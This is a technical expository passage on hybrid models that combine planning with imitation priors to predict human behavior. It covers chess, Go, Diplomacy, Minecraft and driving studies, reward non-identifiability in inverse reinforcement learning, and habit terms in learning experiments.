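In chess, there are far too many continuations to compute Q exactly. Monte Carlo tree search, the planner in the game-playing program AlphaZero, estimates it by exploring a sample of them. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c π0(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried move a in position s, and N(s) is the total for all moves there. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates who will win, and the search averages that estimate into Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, each move's probability is its share of the visits from that position.

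The second term favors moves that are likely under the prior and that the search has rarely tried. The exploration constant c scales this term. Visits roughly follow the prior when c is large and concentrate on the move with the highest estimated value when c is small.

Jacob and colleagues build on a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues, who showed that the visit shares approximately solve a KL-penalized problem. With N simulations, the anchor strength is about c/√N. Jacob and colleagues' searches had 49 simulations beyond the starting position, so c = 2 gives an anchor strength of λ = 0.29, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The anchor weakens as the search gets longer, so a value of c that works well with 50 simulations gives only a tenth of that strength with 5,000.

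Tree search uses the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π0‖π). The solution is then π(a) = λπ0(a)/(m − Q(a)), where m is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with three actions, λ = 0.5 gives 57%, 21% and 22% instead of 53%, 18% and 29%. At λ = 5, the two versions agree to the nearest percent. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical for their purposes.

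A short search may never try the move a person made. Visit shares then give that move zero probability, which makes the held-out loss infinite. Putting the search's final Q estimates into the smooth formula avoids this because the formula gives every move some probability.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested this on Maia, a family of networks that McIlroy-Young and colleagues had trained to imitate chess players on the website Lichess. Each network learned from about 10 million games between players in one rating band and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. The same human games supplied both the prior and the evaluation of positions, so the hybrid added only search and the assumption that players want to win. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on 6,500 later ones.

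The chess columns below are for Maia1900 and players rated 1900 to 1999. Wins are against the same network without search, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Exploration constant | Chess moves matched | Chess loss | Chess wins | Go moves matched | Go loss | Go wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 1.440 | – | 57.8% | 1.388 | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72.2% | 58.1% | 1.362 | 73.2% |
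| 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 79.5% | 58.3% | 1.359 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88.0% | 58.5% | 1.362 | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92.2% | 58.1% | 1.391 | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94.4% | 57.1% | 1.478 | 96.4% |

Moderate search improved the predictions in both games. The best setting lowered the loss by 0.022 nats in chess and 0.029 in Go, which means it gave the moves people made 2% to 3% more probability. These numbers come from the test data, but the choice of setting can't explain the gain, because constants of 10, 5 and 2 all beat the network alone. Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. In chess, the setting that predicted people best also won 88% of its games against the pure imitation policy.

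That matters because the imitation networks are weaker than the people they imitate. Maia1900 appears to play below the average level of its rating band in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to think. Jacob and colleagues did not test the hybrids against people, so we don't know which setting would match the players' strength.

The gains also grew with skill and thinking time, as we would expect if people look ahead. Search improved the match by at most 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 around 1500 and 1.1 around 1900. Among the strongest group, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in 15-minute games with 15 extra seconds per move, although the second figure comes from relatively few games. But search also gives the model more computation per move, and a better imitation network might achieve some of the same gain without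 search. Search may also add less to newer chess models such as Allie and Maia-3.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that adding search significantly hurt the prediction of human moves. They had used the settings of a standard chess engine, which are meant to produce strong play. The last row of the table shows the same effect at c = 0.5, where the hybrid matched fewer moves than the network alone (47.4% compared with 51.1% for players rated around 1100). The earlier result is evidence against a weak anchor, not against search in general.

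The result was different in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously. Ordinary tree search can't handle simultaneous moves, so Jacob and colleagues designed an algorithm called piKL-hedge. Other researchers now use the name piKL for the tree-search version too. On each turn, piKL-hedge draws up to 30 likely sets of orders per player from an imitation policy. It then simulates the players' choices 512 times, and after each round it shifts every player toward orders that would have done well against the others. The choices approach the form π0 exp(Q/λ), where Q is now the average score of a set of orders against the other players' choices.

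At λ = 0.1, the hybrid matched the imitation policy closely in accuracy and loss when predicting human orders, but it scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. Measuring prediction alone would therefore miss the planner's effect on game outcomes. At λ = 0.001, the hybrid was less accurate than the imitation policy but about 6% more accurate than search without a prior, and it scored about 5% higher than that search.

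### Building houses in Minecraft

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues shows most clearly the difference between predicting the next action and reproducing a whole course of behavior. To train an AI assistant for building houses, they needed a simulated person for it to work with. The people they recorded could see the finished house as a translucent blueprint, so the researchers had a good idea of the reward. They gave 1 point for each action that brought the structure closer to the blueprint and subtracted 1 for each that moved it further away. The building area was a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with more than 20,000 possible actions, though most were invalid at any given moment.

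The data came from 18 sessions with five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues compared two reward-based models, three imitation policies trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both, and three piKL hybrids that used those policies as priors. The table includes both reward-based models and the imitation and piKL versions trained on all sessions. The last four columns show how much of a house each model finished when building alone.

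| Model | Loss, solo sessions | Loss, assisted sessions | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Hybrid | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

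PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. Both reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation policy predicted people's actions best, but it had finished only 41% of the house after 10 minutes, compared with 80% for people. The hybrid gave people's actions about 9% less probability than the imitation policy did in solo sessions, but it was the only kind of model that built at close to the human rate. This match is partly by design, because Laidlaw and colleagues considered the building rate when they chose the hybrid's exploration constant.

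The hybrid's disadvantage in loss more than doubled in assisted sessions, from 0.09 to 0.21 nats, possibly because its search assumed that the other player would do nothing. A person can leave some of the work to a helper, but the planner could not account for this.

The best predictor of each action was poor at building a house. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small errors compound, as they did for the network that drove off the road in nuPlan. A simpler reason applies even when errors don't compound. Suppose a person spends half of their actions placing blocks, always in the same order, and the other half walking around. One model always picks the right next block but gives placing a block only a 25% probability at each step. A second model gives it the correct 50% but splits that evenly among the four blocks that the house still needs. The first model predicts better, with a loss of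 0.84 nats per action compared with 1.39 for the second, but it takes twice as long as the person to build the house, while the second finishes on time.

Held-out loss depends on every detail of an action, including the many that don't affect the outcome. A small, consistent bias against making progress adds little to the loss at each step, but its effect accumulates over a session. Loss is the right measure for a model meant to forecast the next action. If other people or machines will interact with the simulated person for a long time, the modeler also has to run the model and compare its results with what people achieve.

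Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and then paired every assistant with every model. The assistants trained with hybrids did best overall, and those trained with the reward-only models did worst. They also tested one hybrid-trained assistant with 16 people, each of whom built the same house under several conditions. The assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks people had to place or break. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such helpers. This supports the training method as a whole, but no participant worked with an assistant trained with the pure imitation model of humans, so the only evidence that training with a hybrid works better comes from simulated people.

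### Simulated drivers with a human anchor

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination within eight seconds and 0 otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The drivers learned by self-play, with copies of one policy controlling all the vehicles in a scene. The prior was an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving.

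This method applies the penalty while training a policy, so driving requires no search. The training loss weights the reinforcement-learning term by 1 − λ and the divergence KL(π0‖π) by λ, with λ = 0.06. These results are from the 200 training scenes, with the same policy controlling every car.

| Model | Human actions matched | Reached destination | Left the road | Hit another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
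| Imitation only | 5.6% | 50% | 13% | 14% |
| Hybrid | 3.3% | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Reward only | 0.2% | 93% | 3% | 4% |

The imitation policy stayed closest to the recorded human paths, and the hybrid's average deviation was about 60% smaller than the reward-only policy's. The imitation policy had matched 97% to 99% of the actions in its training data, but when it controlled the traffic, half of the cars failed to reach their destinations. Noise in the data explains some of these failures. Cornelisse and Vinitsky inferred people's steering and acceleration from recorded positions and rounded them to 651 possible actions. Replaying those actions got the recording car to its destination only 78% of the time.

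In a harder test, one simulated driver was placed among cars that replayed human recordings, in 10,000 new scenes. The hybrid reached its destination 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the reward-only policy and 44% for the imitation policy. It collided in 15% of cases, about as often as the imitation policy and roughly half as often as the reward-only policy. The replayed cars couldn't react, so some of these collisions are weak evidence of how the simulated drivers would cope with real people.

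Cornelisse and Vinitsky left safe distances and traffic rules out of the reward so that the prior would supply them. In the equivalent form r + λ ln π0, the second term replaces everything missing from r. They acknowledge that relying on the prior is less secure here than in board games, where the true reward is known, and that the penalty for deviating from the prior might not make up for what the reward omits.

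Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the approach with about 140 times as much simulated experience and added a penalty of 1 to the reward for a collision or for leaving the road. They varied the amount of human data used to train the prior and counted the collisions the simulated driver caused in replayed human traffic.

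| Model | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | None | 2.1% |
| Hybrid | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Hybrid | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Hybrid | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Hybrid | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% |

On a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, 30 minutes of data raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitation model scored higher, at 0.755, even though it caused more collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of their simple imitation policy limits the score. SPACeR, a 2025 system by Chang and colleagues, anchors its policy to a much larger imitation model trained on the full set of 500,000 scenes.

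The prior also slowed the cars down. Reward-only drivers finished in 38 time steps on average, while the hybrids took 64. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so the reward encourages rushing, whereas people want to arrive on time but don't usually drive as fast as they can. With the prior, the average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 meters. This improvement comes from the prior compensating for a fault in the reward, so the rushing would return if someone reused the reward with a weaker prior.

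### Choosing the anchor strength

The modeler should choose λ using people whose data wasn't used to train the prior. An imitation network fits its training data better than new data, so if λ is chosen on the same people, the prior looks almost perfect and λ comes out too large. Holding out some sessions from each person isn't enough, because people's habits carry over from one session to the next. A safer procedure is to train the prior on one group of people, choose λ on a second and report the loss on a third. If there are few people, the modeler can rotate the groups. Laidlaw and colleagues used cross-validation, which rotates the held-out data, but they don't state that they kept each person's sessions together. Their losses may therefore be a better estimate for new sessions by the same five people than for new people.

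For single decisions with fixed action values, planning improves predictions only when the actions new people choose have a higher mean value than the prior predicts. This is because the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to 1/λ is the mean value of the actions people took minus the mean value the model predicts. In the example with three actions, the prior alone predicts a mean of 0.35. If new people's choices average 0.38, the best λ is about 5, and if they average 0.68, it is about 0.5. If they average 0.35 or less, no λ improves on the prior's predictions.

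In longer tasks, Q depends on λ, so the modeler has to plan again for every candidate value. A sensible set of candidates increases by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and also includes the prior alone. The right value of λ depends on the scale of the rewards and, in tree search, on the number of simulations, so a value that worked in one study can't be assumed to work in another.

An overconfident prior can distort the choice. Adding a separate entropy bonus with weight α, an option that Serra-Gomez and colleagues also consider, changes the solution to

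π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ ln π0(a))/(λ + α))

This raises the prior to a power below one, which flattens it. Fitting α with the reward set to zero shows how much of the improvement comes from flattening alone. Without that comparison, the modeler might credit the planner with an improvement that came from flattening.

A single λ may not fit everyone. In chess, the constant that matched the most moves was 5 for players rated around 1100 and 1500 but 2 for those around 1900, so a weaker pull toward the imitation policy worked best for the stronger players. With enough data, the modeler can choose a value for each group.

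The choice also depends on what the model is for. Laidlaw and colleagues reported three exploration constants for their Minecraft hybrid:

| Exploration constant | Loss, solo sessions | Finished after 3 min | Finished after 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 21% | 65% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.28 | 39% | 82% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% |

The prior alone predicts the next action better than the other settings. In simulations of a whole session, a constant of 50 makes building too slow and a constant of 10 makes it start too fast, so Laidlaw and colleagues settled on 30. A modeler with both aims could set a maximum difference between the simulated and human building rates in advance, then choose the setting with the lowest prediction loss among those within that limit. The human building rates used to choose the setting should come from different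 people than those used to report how well the model matches.

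## Why a good fit cannot show which part is right

Held-out loss measures only a hybrid's combined prediction. If the learned part is flexible enough, a hybrid can contain a badly wrong reward and still predict as well as any model could. This is a problem for people who keep the reward in order to interpret and reuse it, because they need it to be right on its own.

### Any reward fits if the correction is free

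Suppose a hybrid with reward R and correction f predicts a person's actions well. Pick any other reward R′, run the planner on it, and replace the correction with

f′ = f + βQ_R − βQ_R′

where Q_R and Q_R′ are the planner's action values under the two rewards. The new model's total score for an action is then

βQ_R′ + f′ = βQ_R + f

which is exactly the old model's score. Both models give every action in every state the same probability. They therefore have the same loss on the training data, on held-out people and on any amount of further data, so the reward is not identifiable.

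The proof puts no conditions on R′, so it can be the opposite of R, or it can be zero, in which case f′ is a direct behavior model. The planner can be wrong too, because f′ cancels whatever values it produces. Moving the correction inside the reward still doesn't show which part is right, since g′ = g + R − R′ leaves the sum unchanged. The proof does require that f can take any value for each action in each state, which a large neural network can nearly do.

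Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward into behavior, so the planner includes all of a person's biases. Any reward is then compatible with any behavior, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that ignores rewards. Another supposes that whatever people do at each moment is exactly what they want. Both need a description only slightly longer than that of the behavior itself, while an account with real goals and real biases needs a longer one. They conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions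 that can't be inferred from behavior alone. In a hybrid, a limit on f is one such assumption.

### Equal fits, different forecasts

In the three-route example, 60%, 30% and 10% of commuters choose routes that take 10, 15 and 20 minutes. If each route has its own correction, with the first set to zero, some set of corrections reproduces these shares exactly for any penalty w per minute. If roadworks then slow the first route to 20 minutes and the corrections stay the same, the slowdown multiplies that route's odds by exp(−10w), so the forecast depends heavily on w.

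| Penalty w | Loss without f | Loss with f | f, 15-minute route | f, 20-minute route | First route's share after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | 0.898 | −0.69 | −1.79 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.903 | 0.898 | +0.06 | −0.29 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.991 | 0.898 | +0.81 | +1.21 | 7% |

With w = 0, commuters don't mind long trips and happen to like the first route. With w = 0.30, they strongly dislike long trips but like the other two routes for unstated reasons. Both explanations fit the original shares perfectly, so those shares can't show which is right. Even w = −0.15, which means that commuters prefer longer trips, fits perfectly, and it predicts that 87% will take the first route after that route slows down.

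A modeler who fits the reward first and then freezes it gets w = 0.167, as before. The order of fitting determines this value, since any other w would give the same final loss.

The table's two loss columns illustrate an idea that Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, applies to models that combine scientific equations with neural networks. The profile loss is the best loss that each reward can reach once the learned part has adjusted to it:

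J(w) = min over f of L(w, f)

Without a correction, the loss has a single minimum at w = 0.167. When a correction is fitted at each w, the loss is 0.898 for every w, so we learn nothing about w by minimizing it.

The curvature of the loss determines how precisely we can estimate a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this curvature to identify which reward parameters the data can determine. In the route example without f, the curvature at the best fit is the variance of travel time under the predicted choices, about 12 square minutes. With 580 trips, that gives w a standard error of about 0.012. If f is free to adjust, the curvature is zero and the standard error is infinite.

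If a program treats the fitted f as a known constant, its standard errors can hide this ambiguity. It will report a standard error of about 0.012 for every row of the table, although the estimates of w differ between rows by far more than that.

With a real network and limited data, the profile is usually not quite flat. Training may slightly favor rewards that leave a pattern the network can learn more easily. Takeishi's method relies on this tendency, but he acknowledges that it isn't guaranteed to find the right parameters without further assumptions. The correct parameters also may not have the lowest loss.

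A nearly flat profile could explain why the correction in the Tokyo route study pushed the weight on road speed below zero. If the correction can compensate for almost any weight, a small gain in fit is enough to move the weight a long way.

### With a perfect prior, the best reward never affects choice

In a hybrid with a behavioral prior, one reward may fit the data better than all others and still contain no information about the person's goals.

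Suppose the prior π0 already equals the person's policy. The hybrid's expected loss is the lowest possible loss plus the KL divergence from the person's policy to the hybrid's, so the best hybrid is one that matches the person exactly. Its policy is

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

This equals π0 only if Q(s,a) = V(s) for every action the person might take. All those actions then have the same value, so the best-fitting reward never affects choice. A reward of zero is the simplest example.

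*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) inverts the same formula to get a reward from a cloned policy. The reward is a constant times ln(π/p), where π is the cloned policy and p is the prior. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses this definition with a uniform prior, so the reward is higher for actions that people take more often. If the prior were the cloned policy, the reward would be zero everywhere.

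In the route example, if the prior is 60%, 30% and 10% and λ = 1, the loss at w = 0 is 0.898, the lowest possible. At w = 0.167, the value that fitted best without a prior, the hybrid predicts 80%, 17% and 3%, and the loss rises to 1.026. The prior already reflects the commuters' dislike of long trips, so adding the reward counts that dislike twice. The best w is therefore zero even if every commuter hates long trips. But with w = 0, the hybrid still predicts that 60% will take the first route when it slows to 20 minutes.

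Imitation policies are never perfect, and a reward fitted to correct their errors isn't necessarily meaningful. Suppose the prior comes from a small sample and gives 65%, 27% and 8%, while the commuters used to fit the reward still choose 60%, 30% and 10%. Their trips are slightly longer than the prior predicts, so the best-fitting w is about −0.033. This value reflects only the prior's sampling error, even though, taken literally, it means that people prefer longer trips.

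A prior trained on the same people pursuing the same goals therefore already predicts most of the behavior that the reward would explain. This may partly explain why search improved the chess predictions so little. Chess players want to win, but a network trained on their moves has already learned much of what that goal leads them to do.

A prior from a source other than the demonstrations leaves more for the reward to explain, but the inferred reward then depends on that source. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards for simulated robots from the same demonstrations using two priors, both specified in advance. One was uniform, and the other came from a controller they hadn't fitted to the demonstrations. Switching from the uniform prior to the controller raised the average score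 from 3,414 to 3,868 on a hopping task but lowered it from 285 to 208 on a swimming task. Chen and colleagues note that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to separate an unknown prior from the reward.

### The ambiguity that exists without a learned part

Inferring a reward from behavior involves some ambiguity even when the planner is exactly right and there is no learned part. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called a potential, and change the reward to

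r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Researchers call this potential shaping. It raises the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). The differences between action values stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too.

In the old-town example, the change could be a charge of 1 for entering the old town and a refund of 1 for leaving the second junction. Every complete route costs the same as before, and the model still predicts that 67% of drivers will enter. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that potentials are the only ambiguity in the ordinary model when the analyst knows how actions change the state and how much people discount the future.

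This ambiguity is much milder than the one a free correction creates. Two rewards that differ by a potential rank all policies in the same order, but with a free correction, a reward and its opposite fit equally well. In the three-route example, a potential adds the same constant to every route, so the data still determine w when there is no correction. Economists often remove the ambiguity from potentials by fixing the reward of one action, such as replacing a bus engine, in every state. This doesn't help with a free correction, because every reward with that action's value fixed still fits.

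Adding a potential to the reward can still cause wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose a diversion sends motorway traffic through the second junction. Drivers coming from the motorway would then receive the refund without the earlier charge. The original reward predicts that half of all drivers will start on the motorway, but the shaped reward predicts 73%.

### What a reward means when the behavioral model is wrong

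Fitting a reward-based model produces a reward even for people who don't plan as the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that some reward always fits. When β = 1, one such reward is r(s,a) = ln π(a|s), where π is the observed policy. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one across the actions in each state, so every state has a value of zero. Future states therefore add nothing, and the planner reproduces π exactly. For the three routes, the rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30.

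The paper calls such a reward "model-implied" and notes that it may differ from what the person actually wants. The reward describes what a planner of the assumed kind would have to want to behave as the person does. Habits and misread signs therefore show up as preferences, as with the bonus for the gated road in Nottingham.

A reward restricted to a simple form, such as a penalty per minute, may not be able to reproduce behavior exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that in this case, as the amount of data grows, the estimate approaches the allowed reward whose predictions are closest to the person's behavior in KL divergence. For the commuters, that reward has w = 0.167. This value can be a useful summary of their behavior under current conditions even if it isn't their true dislike of travel time. In a hybrid with a free correction, the summary is undefined because every w gives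 equally good predictions.

### Whether better human models give better rewards

No model of human behavior is exactly right, so in practice it matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also raises this question. The best argument that it does is in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

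Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a model can match a person's behavior almost exactly and still infer a badly wrong reward. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The true reward slightly favors low numbers, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is too narrow to change overall behavior much, but the only recorded choice falls inside it, so the model infers a reward that favors high numbers. They consider this unlikely in practice because the person's errors have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

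Their second result is encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's policy differs from the assumed model's policy when both have the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward at a rate of at least c.

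With unlimited data, the model's loss at the true reward exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the KL divergence. The fitted reward can't have a higher loss than the true reward, so their losses differ by at most this divergence. The bound follows because the curvature limits how far apart two rewards with such similar losses can be.

For the three routes without a correction, the curvature is at least 6.7 for w between 0 and 0.30. If the model were off by 0.01 nats at the true w, the fitted w would be within about 0.055 of the true value.

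Log-concavity doesn't always hold. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. They also tested more natural cases, and in all of them smaller model errors still went with smaller reward errors. In simulated mazes, the demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to future rewards. In a lunar-landing game, they misjudged the thrusters or hadn't finished learning to play.

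The researchers also recorded 10 people playing the landing game and trained an imitation policy on their combined play. They treated this policy as the true human behavior, then started with a model of near-optimal play and moved it toward the policy in steps. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the model improved. This is good evidence that a better account of how people act can improve reward inference. But each experiment inferred only one number, which is much easier than recovering a reward with many parameters that can offset one another.

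Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the theory behind the optimistic result assumes only one reward fits best, when potential shaping usually lets several fit equally well unless the modeler restricts the reward. They also consider log-concavity hard to interpret and object to measuring error as the distance between reward parameters. Two people with opposite preferences between tea and coffee can have almost the same parameters if both preferences are weak.

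Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioral model, including the Boltzmann policy, can guarantee an accurate inferred reward when the observed behavior deviates slightly from the model. They measure accuracy with a distance based on how rewards rank policies. A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause large errors. If a potential differs by 100 between two states, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor creates a spurious reward difference of about 1. These are worst cases, and restricting the possible rewards may rule some of them out. The relevant measure of error depends on how the reward will be used. A forecaster can tolerate getting a very weak preference backward, but that mistake may be unacceptable to someone building a machine to maximize the inferred reward.

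Hong and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to a hybrid whose extra accuracy comes from a free f. If the modeler fits f and the reward together, changes to f can exactly offset some changes to the reward. The curvature along these combined changes is zero, so there is no positive c, which the bound requires.

Holding f fixed restores the curvature, but the bound depends on the hybrid's error at the true penalty, which the modeler can't calculate without already knowing that penalty. Suppose the true penalty is 0.30, but the modeler fitted f alongside a penalty of 0.15. The hybrid predicts the shares perfectly, so its measured error is zero. With w = 0.30 and the same f, it would predict 79%, 19% and 3%, an error of 0.106 nats.

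The guarantee is more relevant when the extra accuracy comes from a better planner, such as one that correctly represents how far ahead people look. Such a planner can reduce the error at the true reward as well as at the fitted one. In the landing game, Hong and colleagues knew where the pad was, so they could relate people's mistakes to the actual goal. A correction fitted only to recorded behavior lacks that information and may learn part of the goal as if it were a mistake.

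## Limiting the learned part so that the reward keeps its meaning

Leaving out the correction is the surest way to stop it from absorbing part of the reward, but the reward then has to account for people's habits. Suppose that, for the commuters in the three-route example, each minute of travel lowers a route's score by 0.30, and their habit of taking the slower routes adds 0.81 to the score of the 15-minute route and 1.21 to the score of the 20-minute route. These values reproduce the observed shares, but fitting a model without a correction gives w = 0.167, which understates the commuters' dislike of travel time by 44%.

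The correction therefore has to be flexible enough to represent the habit without also fitting behavior that the reward should explain. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each of which relies on an assumption about what the reward leaves out.

### How an omitted habit distorts the rest of the model

Psychologists know this problem from experiments in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the outcomes. In the standard model, an outcome R moves the chosen option's value toward R by a fraction α, called the learning rate:

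Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

People who repeat choices out of habit will stick with an option even after a bad outcome. A model without a habit term can reproduce this by using a lower learning rate for outcomes that are worse than expected. This could explain why researchers who fitted separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes often found that the first was higher, which they took to mean that people learn more from good news.

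Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated people who learned equally from good and bad outcomes but tended to repeat their choices. As Katahira had found earlier, fitting a model without a habit term wrongly gave a higher learning rate for good outcomes. Adding a term hC to each option's score reduced this error. C is a fading record of how often the person has recently chosen the option, and h is the strength of the habit, so hC is an additive correction f. When the simulated people instead had unequal learning rates and no habit, fitting a model with a habit term but a single learning rate wrongly indicated a habit.

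Sugawara and Katahira then ran the experiment online. In one version, 143 people saw only the chosen option's outcome. Without a habit term, the learning rate was clearly higher for good outcomes than for bad ones (4.7 times the standard error of the difference). The difference shrank to 2.3 standard errors with a bonus for only the most recent choice, and disappeared with the fading record of earlier choices. A second version, which showed the outcomes of both options, gave the same pattern. A habit term that is too simple therefore leaves part of the distortion in place. When they applied the full model to two published datasets, the difference in learning rates remained in one of them.

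Even the right habit term doesn't fully solve the problem. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, reanalyzed ten published experiments. The difference in learning rates was significant in all ten when the model had no habit term, and in six when it had one. They then simulated people who had equal learning rates and whose habits were as strong as the participants', and fitted the model that allows both habits and unequal learning rates. The fits showed a false difference in learning rates in nearly every experiment.

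One cause was a common fitting procedure that pulls the estimated strength of the habit toward zero. In a test with known parameters, this procedure underestimated the habit's strength by 0.29 on average and overestimated the difference in learning rates by 0.031. Fitting without the pull reduced the false difference, but eliminating it took about 7,000 choices per person in simulations of one common design. The researchers estimate that it would take about 100,000 with the pull. Most of these experiments had 200 to 400 choices per person.

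Some of the effect is probably real. Vidal-Perez and colleagues compared the results of ten experiments with simulations of equal learners, and five still showed a significant difference, as did the ten combined. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) also cites a meta-analysis that detected both unequal learning and habit. But the distortion could go further than a biased learning rate. Collins (2025) reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 people in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* and found that a combination of working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained their learning best. Neither part worked like the standard model.

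Behavior alone may not show whether people learn unequally or act from habit. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and colleagues looked for unequal learning in people's tendency to settle on one of two equally good options, but simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues produce the same tendency from habit alone.

The outcomes in these experiments were visible, so the rewards weren't in doubt, and the error affected the account of how people learn from them. In the route example, the same kind of error changes w. The result about the fitting procedure matters for both, because pulling a habit's strength toward zero is a penalty on the size of f. The fitting procedure then uses the reward-driven part to explain, as far as it can, whatever the penalty keeps out of f.

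### Penalizing the size of the correction

A size penalty does have a good justification under certain conditions. It comes from APHYNITY, a method that Yin and colleagues published in 2021 for physical systems whose equations are partly known, such as a pendulum with unknown friction. The model predicts how fast the system changes by adding a neural network f to the known terms. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, give a simplified version of the argument. The modeler minimizes

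‖y − wφ − f‖² + λ₂‖f‖²

where y is the measured rate of change, φ stands for the known terms, w for their weights, and ‖·‖² for the mean square over the data. The constant λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty and has no connection with the anchor strength λ.

For any given w, the known terms leave a residual r = y − wφ. The best f is then r/(1 + λ₂), and substituting it into the objective leaves

(λ₂/(1 + λ₂)) ‖r‖²

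The factor in front doesn't depend on w, so the best w is the ordinary least-squares estimate for any positive λ₂. The average product of the least-squares residuals and each known term is zero. The network therefore learns nothing that the known terms could have explained.

This argument needs a measured y. With choices, we see which route a person took but not how strongly they preferred it. A similar result still holds if the modeler adds a penalty of (κ/2)Σf(a)² to the prediction loss. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each correction is zero, which gives

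f(a) = (observed share − predicted share)/κ

The slope with respect to w is also zero, so the predicted mean travel time equals the observed one. Multiplying each f(a) by the route's minutes and adding up the results therefore gives zero, which means the correction is orthogonal to travel time at any penalty strength.

When κ is very small, the model reproduces the shares exactly with the smallest possible correction. To find this correction, we take the logarithms of the three shares and subtract their mean, which gives 0.828, 0.135 and −0.963. The least-squares line through these values falls by 1.79 over ten minutes, so w = 0.179. The corrections are the residuals from this line, −0.068, +0.135 and −0.068, which give the middle route a small bonus. As κ increases, the corrections shrink and w approaches 0.167, its value without a correction.

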